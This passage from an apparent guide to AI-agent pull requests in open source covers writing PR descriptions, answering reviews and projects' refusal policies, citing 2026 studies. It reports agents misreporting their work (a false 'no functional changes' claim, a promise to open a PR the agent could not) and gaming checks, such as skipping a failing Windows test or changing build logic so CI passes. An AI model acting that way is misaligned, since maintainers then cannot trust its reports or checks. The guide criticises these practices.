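> This PR consolidates duplicated logic in the date parsing module to make it easier to read and maintain. It doesn't change functionality, and all tests pass.

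The statement that there are no functional changes is false. A year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but the copy in the range function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, so it accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. The new shared function rejects it. CI passes because the project's tests use the years 2000, 2023 and 2024, for which all three copies agree. Rejecting the date may be an improvement, or it may break imports from Excel, which treats 1900 as a leap year. The maintainers should decide which behaviour they want, but the description doesn't mention the difference.

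The agent could have found the problem by comparing the old and new functions on a large set of dates. Its operator could then have left the range function alone and written:

> Use one leap-year rule for single dates and dates with times
>
> Why: In issue 412, a maintainer asked for a shared rule after having to fix the 29 February crash in two places.
>
> What changes: `parse_date` and `parse_datetime` now call `is_leap_year`. I removed their own copies of the rule. Results and error messages should stay the same.
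>
> How to check: `python compare_parsers.py` runs the old and new versions of both functions on every combination of year (1–9999), month (1–12) and day (1–31), including dates that don't exist. All 3,719,628 combinations gave matching results for both functions. I did not test unusual time zones.
>
> What I left out: `parse_range` accepts 29 February 1900, and the other two functions don't. The shared rule would change that, so I asked about it in issue 431.
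>
> AI disclosure: ExampleAgent wrote the code and the comparison script. I read both and ran the script. I use this library in a clinic's booking system and will fix any problems this change causes. – Ana Ruiz

| Vague description | Usable description | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Refactor date parsing module" | Names the rule and the functions it affects | Maintainers can tell from the title who should review it |
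| "Improves the readability and maintainability" | Links to a maintainer's request and the problem behind it | The reviewer doesn't have to work out whether the project wants the change |
| "Consolidating duplicated logic" | Lists what the agent added and removed | The reviewer can spot anything in the code that isn't on the list |
| "No functional changes" | Specifies what should stay the same and leaves out the function that would change | The reviewer has a specific claim to test, and can deal with 1900 separately |
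| "All tests pass" | Gives a comparison, a command to repeat it and a gap in the testing | The reviewer can check far more dates than the project's tests cover, without writing a new test |
| No person named | Names someone who read the code, uses the library and will fix problems | The maintainers know whom to ask now and after the merge |

The usable description is longer because a claim that behaviour is unchanged needs support. A spelling fix needs only a sentence and the disclosure. In either case, the operator should check the description against the final code just before submitting, since a late edit can make an accurate description wrong.

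## Answering review comments

Reviewers may have questions about even a well-prepared pull request. They also use comments to share knowledge of the project and negotiate design trade-offs, as *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) points out. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 82.4% of respondents said that a professional response to initial feedback would strongly influence whether they found a newcomer's AI-authored pull request credible. None of the other nine signals they rated scored higher.

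### What happens in review conversations

Most agent-authored pull requests have no recorded review by a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found no recorded review at all for 61.4% of the 33,596 in AIDev's popular repositories. Only AI reviewers commented on another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans', so they don't seem to avoid pull requests because an agent wrote them.

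People did comment differently on agents' work. In the same repositories, 25.9% of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% of those on humans' pull requests. Duma and colleagues call this steering and distinguish it from direct review. The two overlap, because someone who tells an agent to fix an error may have found it by reading the code. The direct-review category also includes comments as short as "thanks".

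*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code, from 300 projects between 2022 and November 2025. People started 116,874 of these on human-written code and 6,519 on agent-written code, and AI reviewers started the rest. The conversations that people started averaged about 1.97 comments on agent-written code, compared with 1.76 on human-written code. This 11.8% increase amounts to roughly one extra comment for every five conversations.

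Zhong and colleagues counted code as agent-written only if an agent's own account had opened the pull request, so agents' work submitted from a developer's account counted as human-written. They report that 47.6% of conversations on human-written code led to a related change that the project merged, compared with 17.5% on agent-written code. This gap doesn't show that agents ignore reviewers, because the figure for human-written code covers conversations in which the author replied, while the figure for agent-written code covers only those that ended before the agent replied. About two-thirds of the conversations on agent-written code continued past that point. The longer these conversations went on, the more likely they were to continue and the less likely the next human comment was to lead directly to a change.

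Reviewers ask agents fewer questions. Requests for clarification made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. Comments that only suggested a change, without asking anything or pointing out a weakness, made up 11.7% for human-written code and 32.6% for agent-written code.

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,450 review comments on 3,177 agent-authored pull requests into twelve themes. The model's labels matched a person's for 79% of a test sample. Features and logic accounted for 38.5% of the comments, simplifying or restructuring code for 14%, documentation for 11.4%, style for 10.3%, undoing changes for 10%, and tests for a little over 5%. The other six themes, including security, performance and build settings, each made up less than 4%.

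Comments about documentation were more common on merged pull requests than on rejected ones (13.0% against 10.1%), while comments about tests were more common on rejected ones (6.5% against 5.4%). Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers ask for better documentation when they already consider the code sound. The differences are small, though, and they didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

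Agents often need to learn how a particular project works. Farrag cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, such as explaining the project's context or enforcing its conventions. Agents also make ordinary mistakes. Watanabe and colleagues read the revisions to 214 merged Claude Code pull requests and found that 47.7% of the revisions fixed bugs. In one case, the agent's code only issued a warning when a file operation failed, and the revision made the program stop instead.

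### Silence and relayed replies

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that projects rejected after a person had given feedback, and found that contributors had abandoned some of them without responding. The share is 3.8% in the paper's text but 10% in a summary box.

People also abandon their own pull requests. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), a study of 14,234 stalled pull requests from 19 popular projects, cites an earlier analysis of 354 abandoned ones in which most contributors left without explanation. Some projects have a bot that labels a pull request as stale after 60 days of inactivity and closes it a week later. By then, the reviewer has spent time on comments that nobody used. An agent that stops running after it opens a pull request won't see the comments, so its operator has to watch for them.

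Other contributors reply within minutes, but with model-written text that nobody seems to have edited. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the query engine DataFusion, writes that he learns little from such replies and doubts that the contributors learn anything either.

At SwiftTerm, de Icaza has met contributors he calls "Promptsplainers", who trust a model's confident explanation over a maintainer's experience. When a maintainer points out a flaw, these contributors paste the comment into a chat and paste the answer back without investigating the code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) credits Niklas Gruhn with coining "meat proxy" for people who blindly relay AI output. Willison advises reading, understanding and checking the output, then writing a response in your own words.

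An invented example shows why relaying adds cost. Suppose a maintainer takes four minutes to write a comment that a person can follow and six minutes to check each revision, and each revision has an independent 50% chance of being right. The average time the maintainer spends is:

expected time = (minutes to write + minutes to check) ÷ chance that a revision is right

This gives an average of 20 minutes. If the maintainer instead gives a one-minute instruction to an equally reliable agent of their own, the average is 14 minutes, and they don't have to wait for anyone. But if the contributor understands the problem well enough to get 90% of revisions right, the average falls to about 11 minutes. A contributor can therefore save the maintainer time by adding knowledge that the model lacks, but someone who only relays comments doesn't add any knowledge.

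Relaying feedback to a model also defeats a maintainer's attempt to teach. The LLVM project objects that it "doesn't help anyone grow". De Icaza is more patient than Lamb about relayed replies, pointing out that there is still a person on the other end whom he can teach to use the tools responsibly.

Some projects have rules for replies. Apache Wayang's *ai tooling policy* requires people to write their own comments in pull request discussions. If an AI tool posts a comment, the contributor must label it and must not present it as their own words.

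### Revisions that create more work

An agent can reply promptly and still not do what the reviewer asked. In a few of the rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues read, agents kept doing this through several rounds of feedback. In the website repository of Reflex, a web framework, a reviewer lost patience with Devin over its claim to have "deleted 200 lines".

An agent can also promise something it can't do. Zhong and colleagues describe a review in Agoric's software development kit where a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its change into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests. The conversation ran to 16 turns, and the reviewer eventually asked the agent to mention such limits before making an offer.

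GitHub lets people mark a comment as resolved, but that mark doesn't show that anyone fixed the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the company Beko where 73.8% of automated review comments were resolved, and cautions that such rates need separate evidence that the problems were fixed. An agent should leave it to the reviewer to mark a comment as resolved.

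Unrelated edits are another problem because the reviewer has to read them too. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers asked three Claude models to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 did so in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. When the researchers added a checker, which found nothing to fix, all three models left the code alone in every run.

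Five pull requests are too few to show how often this happens in real projects. But the result suggests that operators shouldn't respond to one specific comment by telling an agent to review and improve the whole pull request.

An agent can also get a build to pass by weakening a test. Suppose a reviewer mentions that the new leap-day test fails on Windows, and the agent sets the test to skip Windows. CI passes, but the code still crashes on Windows. In a January 2026 discussion on the Apache Arrow mailing list, Gang Wu called AI tools notorious for fixing test failures "using wrong approaches".

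Changes to build settings carry a similar risk. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) points out that a passing build gives no independent assurance about a patch that changed the logic used to check it. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of agents' pull requests that changed both the program and its build or deployment files were merged without human inspection. Many of those changes were probably legitimate, so the figures don't show how often agents weaken checks to make a build pass.

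### When automated fixes are welcome

Some reviewers want an agent to fix a problem without discussion. Thomas Karpiniec argues in *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026) that careful written feedback can waste time when everyone on a team uses language models. The reviewer's model finds a bug, the reviewer writes it up politely, and the pull request's author pastes the comment into another model. Karpiniec calls this a "double meat proxy". He now sometimes has his own model write the fix and adds it to the pull request along with his approval.

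He limits the argument to projects where the team already works this way. He wouldn't do the same by default when contributing to an open source project, where he would be "very uncomfortable" asking a stranger to deal with code he hadn't read in detail himself.

The steering comments that Duma and colleagues counted show that people do request automated fixes. For example, Ehsani and colleagues quote a reviewer on the Hyperlight project who told Copilot to fix the merge conflicts and added, "if you cannot fix these then close the PR". The reviewer chose the task and said what should happen if the agent failed. It's easy to check whether the conflicts are gone, though someone still has to confirm that the merged code is right.

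At Google, a tool called FlowAgent suggests fixes for failing tests without being asked. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) reports interviews with its users. One was pleased that it had fixed a test while they worked on something else, and another liked getting a second view from an agent with fresh context. Three complained of wrong or irrelevant suggestions, and two of them also said that some arrived after they had started their own fix. Developers could preview a suggestion before deciding whether to apply it, so a bad one wasted little more than the time they spent reading it.

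An unrequested fix on an open source pull request is harder to ignore, because it changes code that the reviewer has already read. LLVM's draft policy, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, accepts opt-in review tools that keep a human in the loop. An agent should likewise push a fix without its operator's approval only if the project allows this, the maintainer asked the agent for that particular fix, and the fix is small and has a clear test of success. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers when they would let an agent propose fixes for review comments, but their paper gives no results for that question, so these conditions rest on a few examples and interviews.

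### How to answer one comment

Suppose the leap-day fix raises Python's general `ValueError` when someone enters 29 February 2025, and a maintainer comments, "Please use our own error here." The agent should handle the comment as follows:

1. Restate the request, naming the function and the behaviour it affects. If the comment could mean two different things, ask which one the maintainer wants before changing any code.
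2. Change only what the comment covers, in a separate commit so that the maintainer can see what is new. Report any other problems to the operator.
3. Run the relevant check and give the command and the result. If the check itself seems wrong, explain why and let the maintainer decide whether to change it.
4. Mention anything that remains uncertain.
5. Hand over to the operator if the question is about what the change is for or how the software should be designed.
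6. Withdraw the pull request if neither the agent nor the operator can answer.

If the project allows automated replies, the agent could then write:

> You asked for `parse_date` to raise the library's `InvalidDate` error for dates that don't exist. Commit 4e1a7c makes that change and updates the one test that expected `ValueError`. `pytest tests/test_parse.py` passes. I don't know whether other programs rely on `ValueError` here. – ExampleAgent, operated by Ana Ruiz

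The agent may update that test because the maintainer asked for a change to the behaviour it checks. If the project's maintainers want people to write their own replies, Ana should read the new commit, run the test and answer in her own words.

Admitting uncertainty may delay approval. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 43.9% of respondents would block an AI-authored pull request if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. This gives an agent an incentive to sound certain. But a maintainer who knows about the possible problem with `ValueError` can check for it before the next release instead of hearing about it from users. The version of DataFusion's policy that Lamb commented on (as alamb) also tells authors to call out "unknowns and assumptions".

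Suppose the maintainer asks whether the library should treat the invalid date 29 February 2025 as 1 March instead of raising an error. The agent could implement either behaviour, but no test can show which one users need. Ana can explain why her clinic needs an error, and the agent should stop revising the code until the maintainers decide.

The agent should also hand over to Ana after two failed attempts at the same request. She may be able to see that the agent has misunderstood the request, or ask the maintainer for an example. The choice of two attempts is a judgement, but Zhong and colleagues' data support having a limit, since conversations with agents that are already long tend to get longer.

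Comments from AI reviewers need more checking than comments from people. In Zhong and colleagues' data, projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. The agent should confirm that the problem exists before changing anything, and follow the maintainer if the maintainer and the AI reviewer disagree.

If Ana can't answer a question either, she should close the pull request herself rather than leave it for a bot to close two months later. She should say in her closing comment which parts work, what remains unanswered and whether someone else may use the code. A maintainer who still wants the fix can then continue without repeating the review.

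## How projects turn contributions away

Some projects now receive more contributions than their maintainers have time to discuss, so the maintainers refuse some with little or no review. They may close a single pull request, ban its author, limit how many pull requests each outsider can have open, or stop accepting outside contributions altogether. Broader measures save more time but also keep out more good work.

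### How much the load has grown

In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, respondents from projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that close to a third of the pull requests they receive are low quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. As Zorz reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), maintainers of large projects now worry most about burnout, and those of smaller projects about code quality. Large projects have more reviewers to share the work, but their respondents also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. All of these findings are based on respondents' impressions, and the survey counts low-quality and AI-generated pull requests together, even though some of the AI-generated code may be good.

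Counting pull requests can understate the extra work. Madelyn Olson, who maintains the Valkey database, told TFiR, a technology news site, that the project had seen about 30% more pull requests since December 2024 but about 500% more changed lines. The average pull request therefore changed about 4.6 times as many lines as before.

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for the same pressure in the records of 294 popular projects. They made a counterfactual time-series estimate: they fitted a model to weekly figures from 2023 and 2024, used it to forecast 2025, and treated the gap between the forecast and the actual figures as the effect of AI-assisted contribution. The data included 1.2 million pull requests, not counting those from accounts marked as bots.

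| Contributors | Pull requests per week, compared with forecast | Merge rate, compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Recurring | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time | +5.8% | −18.2% |

One-time contributors are people who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue. Their merge rate fell 18.18% relative to the forecast, or about nine percentage points, from roughly 50% to roughly 41%.

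Across all 294 projects, one-time contributors sent only about 25 more pull requests a week than forecast, while recurring contributors sent about 497 more. One-time contributors were therefore not the main source of growth in 2025. The recurring group includes trusted regulars, but also anyone whose agent opens a dozen pull requests in an afternoon.

GitHub also grew in 2025, and the mix of contributors may have shifted, so something other than AI use could explain the findings. Afroz and colleagues acknowledge this, and they couldn't see which contributors used AI. They ran a placebo test in which they treated January 2024 as the date of the change. The test correctly found no effect for pull requests, but it did find one for issues, so the findings about issues are less reliable. The test makes it less likely that the method finds effects where there are none, but it can't show that AI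 caused the change in 2025.

The overall merge rate also fell by less than either group's rate, which is odd because the groups' shares of the total barely changed. This is probably because the researchers forecast each series separately, so the forecasts may be inconsistent. The drop for one-time contributors is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but the 18.18% figure looks more precise than it is.

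### Pull requests that maintainers label as slop

Some maintainers write "slop" in the title or label of a pull request when they reject it. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular, established repositories for this and similar terms. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. The earliest dates from July 2024. Contributors opened 62 of them in January 2026 and 342 in May. The monthly number then stayed about level through July.

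Projects merged 11 (0.6%) of the 1,786 contributions, and 27 were still open. The other 97.9% were closed without a merge, half of them within about six hours. Bots closed 5.9% of these and the contributors themselves closed 4.1%, so maintainers closed the remaining 90% by hand.

The merge rate is low almost by definition, because a maintainer who intends to merge a change has no reason to call it slop. The speed is more informative, because six hours leaves little time for discussion. The median pull request received one comment.

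Two-thirds of the pull requests linked to an issue, so most contributors had at least given their agents a recorded issue to work on. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of the pull requests, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. In 4.1% of cases the contributor protested, for example by denying using AI or insulting the maintainers.

The pull requests were mostly small, with medians of 37 changed lines, two files and one commit, so a project can't filter out most of them by refusing large changes. Raskin and colleagues compare these figures with a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests, which found the same medians for files and commits, but projects in that study merged 84.73% of the pull requests.

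The most common reasons for flagging or closing them were as follows. A pull request could have more than one.

| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 | – |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – |
| Change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | – |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
| No value to the project | 92 | – |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
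| Author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicate of another open pull request | 76 | – |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 | – |

Maintainers gave no reason for turning away 439 pull requests, about a quarter of those that Raskin and colleagues could still read, although the researchers write that most had no stated reason. Two projects accounted for 339 of the 439. In the other projects, maintainers gave no reason about a tenth of the time. The researchers suspect that maintainers don't explain because they are fatigued, though a project may also have a policy of not replying.

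The same two projects supply about 42% of all the data. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, had 454 pull requests, and click, a Python library for command-line programs, had 291. The median affected repository had four or five pull requests.

The figure of 76 repositories is a minimum, because the search couldn't find projects that close such pull requests without labelling them. Some maintainers also delete them, and seven disappeared between collection and reading. The increase over time may partly reflect wider use of the word "slop" rather than more of these contributions. Some of the labelled work may be bad code that beginners wrote themselves. Raskin and colleagues find the small number of protests somewhat reassuring on this point, but a newcomer who gets an insulting label may leave without protesting.

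### Closing pull requests and banning their authors

Closing contributions without much review is also the most common response in written policies. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures in their sample of policies and sorted them into ten kinds.

| Countermeasure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
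| Restrict new or external users | 9 | 4.8% |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Publicly denounce the user | 3 | 1.6% |

These counts show what maintainers have announced, not how often they act on it or whether it works. The announcement alone may have some effect, because contributors know what to expect and maintainers can cite it when they reject a contribution.

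Projects differ in how much chance they give contributors to object before a pull request is closed. The database rqlite reserves the right to close anything that looks thoughtless "without comment". The testing tool Vitest labels suspected agent work "maybe automated" and closes it after three days unless a real person responds. Vitest's approach keeps unwanted pull requests open slightly longer, but a genuine contributor can prevent the closure by replying.

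Projects also differ in what they ban people for. Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, bans people who repeatedly send low-quality pull requests. The video program OBS Studio may ban someone for low-effort or incorrect AI-assisted submissions, and doesn't require repeated offenses. The Python library Requests permanently bans any account that behaves like a bot, for example by opening pull requests in bulk, even if the account belongs to a person.

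Bans, disclosure forms and public shaming most affect people who are honest or care about their reputation. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the download tool curl, tried banning people who had used AI to write false security reports, but those who didn't care about their accounts could open new ones the next day. LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, reports that he also tried a form asking people whether they had used AI to write their reports. Three or four answered honestly before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

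### Limits on who can open a pull request

Closing and banning both happen after a maintainer has received the work. Since February 2026, GitHub has also let projects prevent pull requests from being opened. A project can restrict new pull requests to collaborators, meaning people with write access, while still letting everyone read and comment on existing ones. It can also turn pull requests off, which removes the tab and the old discussions in it. GitHub recommends turning them off mainly for copies of projects that are hosted elsewhere and for code that its owners only want to display.

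In June 2026, GitHub added a less drastic option, a cap on how many pull requests each person without write access can have open at once. The cap excludes drafts but includes pull requests that an agent opens for the user. Maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them write access. Later that month, GitHub extended its controls to issues.

A cap is meant to make contributors choose which patches to send. Suppose a contributor's agent has written ten patches, the project would merge three of them, and every patch takes 20 minutes to review. If the contributor sends all ten, the maintainer spends 67 minutes per good change. With a cap of three, a contributor who reads the patches first might send two good ones and one bad one, which reduces the time to 30 minutes per good change. If the contributor instead picks three at random, the queue is shorter, but the maintainer still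 spends 67 minutes per good change on average.

The cap may also improve maintainers' morale. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building agents, told GitHub that it has "helped us want to review pull requests again", because he knows that nobody has just opened five or ten bad ones. GitHub published this endorsement to promote the feature, so it isn't evidence of how most maintainers feel. But the effect is plausible, because a maintainer who expects the next pull request to be worthless has little reason to read it, and good contributions then go unread too.

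A cap limits the number of pull requests but not their size, so a contributor can respond by putting more into each one. It also doesn't stop someone from opening one pull request in each of several hundred projects. GitHub has said it is exploring controls that work across repositories.

Some maintainers want limits that depend on the issue instead. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026), one developer asked for a setting that would let only people assigned to an issue open a pull request. This would suit projects that agree on work before anyone starts it. GitHub replied that it was planning more detailed controls, which could automatically exempt people based on account age, merged pull requests in the repository or organisation membership.

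### Apache DataFusion in autumn 2026

The maintainers of Apache DataFusion, a query engine, dislike turning people away but ran out of time to handle every contribution. In an earlier discussion of the project's AI policy, Andrew Lamb, one of the maintainers, had written that the project didn't close pull requests very often and predicted that large ones would stall.

Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, calls the philosophy behind this the golden rule. Opening a pull request used to take substantial effort, and he felt that anyone who had made that effort was owed a review. He believes this helped the project grow.

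DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 in less than three hours. Others sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories in 30 days, and some had opened over 500 in total. Lamb could no longer give everyone a careful review. He found this "deeply demotivating", and it made him question the future of open source.

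The project changed four things:

- Contributors without write access may have at most three open pull requests, not counting drafts.
- The AI policy asks agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close those without it more quickly.
- A script labels "Prolific Authors" who are probably putting little effort into each pull request. Maintainers close their work much sooner if they don't answer comments or if they reply with unedited agent output.
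- CI runs in the contributor's own copy of the repository, using the contributor's allowance of machine time.

The last change has the clearest result. On some days, CI jobs had waited more than seven hours to start, and they now wait minutes. The change is also the fairest of the four, because it shifts a burden to the person who creates it without judging anyone's motives. However, people with small allowances may find it harder to test large changes.

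The cap's effect is harder to judge. It would have stopped the account that opened 12 pull requests in one burst, but 170 people with three each can still fill a queue of 500. Apache DataFusion's *Contributor guide* presents the cap as a way to help reviewers focus on fewer pull requests. Lamb adds that it makes contributors explain which changes matter most to them, which helps him decide where to spend his time. But the number of open pull requests was still climbing in December, and he doesn't expect that to change.

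Maintainers also stopped accepting patches that add special cases to the code that plans nested queries, and the project began work on a general design. Several contributors had each added a special case, and each patch introduced bugs that gave wrong results. No contributor could have seen this problem from their own patch alone, which may have worked well for the query they cared about.

Because Lamb refuses more contributions, he can ask more of the ones he reviews. One pull request began with over 1,200 lines of changes that were hard to verify. After several rounds of review, the project merged a 191-line version that showed clearly what would change. That kind of review is only worth doing if the contributor reads the comments. Lamb now plans to give most of his attention to people who use DataFusion and want to understand it.

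He also came to see that his earlier patience had left him less attention for everyone else. Contributors who ignored his comments were, in his words, "effectively stealing my attention". But he thinks most of them meant well. Someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open source projects may have no idea how this affects the maintainers.

### Vouching and account checks

A project can also decide whom to trust before looking at any code. Under a vouching system, newcomers can't contribute until someone the project already trusts endorses them. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, has published one called Vouch. Raskin and colleagues list such systems among the ways communities have adapted.

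With vouching, maintainers judge each contributor once instead of judging each pull request. This saves a lot of time when someone contributes often, but very little when they have only one fix to offer. It also favours people who already know someone on the project. A student who has found a real bug may not, and sending a pull request used to be the usual way to get to know people there.

Automatic checks of a contributor's account avoid that problem, but they can flag beginners. A bot on the transformers project flags pull requests based on the author's profile, and lists a new GitHub account and an unusually high number of copied repositories within 24 hours as common reasons. Copying many repositories in a day is a fairly good sign that someone has sent an agent to many projects. A new account is a much weaker sign, because beginners have new accounts too. People who want to get past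 the check can also use an old account.

Some bots give contributors a chance to show they are genuine. One on Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks for a screenshot or video: "If you're human and tested it". Raskin and colleagues also quote a closing message on Electron that invites people to resubmit if the closure was a mistake. These requests take a genuine contributor a few minutes. Screenshots will probably become less useful for telling people from agents as agents get better at running software and capturing the results, but they would at least be evidence that the change works.

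### curl closes its doors for a month

curl's problem was security reports rather than pull requests, but its maintainers have tried more ways of turning contributions away than most, and they have described the results in public.

For six years, curl paid people who found security flaws. By July 2025, according to Afroz and colleagues, only about 5% of the submissions were valid. Stenberg's team ended the payments at the end of January 2026 and moved security reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub. A month later it moved the reports back to HackerOne but did not resume the payments. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake.

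Ending the payments seemed to work. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, bad reports were no longer a problem and 15–16% of submissions described a confirmed vulnerability. Ending the payments can't be the whole explanation, because AI tools were also improving quickly and nearly every report now showed signs of their use. Maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

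But the number of reports had doubled since 2025. If 5% is a fair figure for that year, the share that described real flaws had tripled, which means about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities. These better reports added to the team's workload because they couldn't be closed in a few seconds. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg described more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed. He said he was working more than ever before and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours.

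In July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relieved within days. They took holidays, improved the documentation, and reviewed queued pull requests for features they liked. He recalls no negative comments and says the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long while.

Closing submissions caused fewer problems than Stenberg had feared. Issues and pull requests piled up while people were away, but the team later cleared them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, reports that the expected surge of reports didn't come when submissions reopened. Seven arrived in the first week, and one described a real flaw of low severity. People may have found more in July than these reports suggest, because some may have reported their findings elsewhere or lost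 interest.

Nobody knows whether attackers took advantage of the month when curl's official reporting channel was closed, but the risk was real. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the researcher had found the flaw in early July, the channel would have stayed closed for weeks.

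The relief didn't last, and in October the team began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the flood of reports had left all the key maintainers overloaded and "brought to the brink". More than 90% of past submissions had been below high severity. Outsiders can now help to assess and fix these flaws, but attackers can also read about them before a fix is released, which Stenberg considers unfortunate but unavoidable.

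A code project that stops accepting pull requests loses fixes, bug reports in the form of patches, and possible successors to its maintainers, though its users don't immediately become less safe. ezyang (2026) notes in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* that some projects have refused all outside contributions because AI-generated pull requests overwhelmed them. Hosting platforms can also refuse contributions for all the projects they host. Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, an alternative to GitHub, changed its terms of service to ban contributions generated by language models.

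### Which measures people would adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about their responses to AI-generated contributions and collected 11 remedies. They then asked 229 open source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one in their own projects.

| Remedy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Use stricter CI checks | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs, unreviewed | Low | 71% |
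| Check that contributors understand their change | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for intent or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions by account age, size and similar signs | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Review the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
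| Require verified identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share triage among more people | High | 34% |

The researchers judged the effort themselves from the interviews. Respondents mostly preferred remedies that took little effort, which makes sense for people already short of time. The least popular remedy was sharing the work of sorting submissions among more people. It is the only one that adds reviewers instead of removing contributions, and it requires volunteers many projects don't have.

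The survey measures what people would be willing to do, not whether it would work. Stricter CI will stop untested patches, but not patches that pass the tests and solve the wrong problem.

Among remedies that take more than a little effort, the most popular is checking that contributors understand their change. Afroz and colleagues suggest asking questions that are easy for someone who has worked on the problem but tedious for someone with fifty pull requests, such as which alternatives the contributor tried and why they failed. An agent can answer these questions too. Afroz and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to get past such checks, and that an AI tool for judging engagement could be fooled as easily as a maintainer.

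### What it costs newcomers

The same researchers warn of a "rigidity trap", in which a project under pressure closes the routes by which newcomers join. Its maintainers regain free time immediately, but years later they have nobody to replace them. Mentors on a mailing list the researchers studied described early signs of this. One group had stopped assigning issues, and another had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years.

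Suppose strangers send a project 100 pull requests a month, 80 careless and 20 serious, and each takes 20 minutes to review. A bot that closes pull requests from new accounts stops 60 of the careless ones and 5 of the serious ones, saving the maintainers 21 hours 40 minutes. As in the earlier example about newcomers, assume that each serious contributor has a 5% chance of becoming a regular who saves the project 40 hours. The five rejected serious contributors would then have saved it ten hours on average, so the filter is worthwhile, even allowing for the loss of a few useful patches.

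Now suppose the flood subsides and only 20 careless pull requests arrive each month, along with still 20 serious ones. The bot stops 15 careless and 5 serious ones. This saves 6 hours 40 minutes, but the project still loses ten hours of future work. One in four of the people the bot turns away is now a serious contributor, compared with one in thirteen during the flood.

The maintainers are unlikely to notice that the filter has become harmful, because they see the short queue but not the people who left. A project that uses such a filter should therefore set a date to review it and have someone read a random sample of the contributions it closed.

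No study has followed rejected newcomers to find out how many were serious or how many would have stayed. Hora and colleagues call for this research.

Letting newcomers in also takes up maintainers' time. In the Linux Foundation survey, most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to take part, but more said that new contributors need extra mentoring than said they need less. A project that lets everyone in but has no time to answer them isn't really open to them. A serious newcomer is better off with a limit of three pull requests if it means somebody reads them.

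## What an agent does after a refusal

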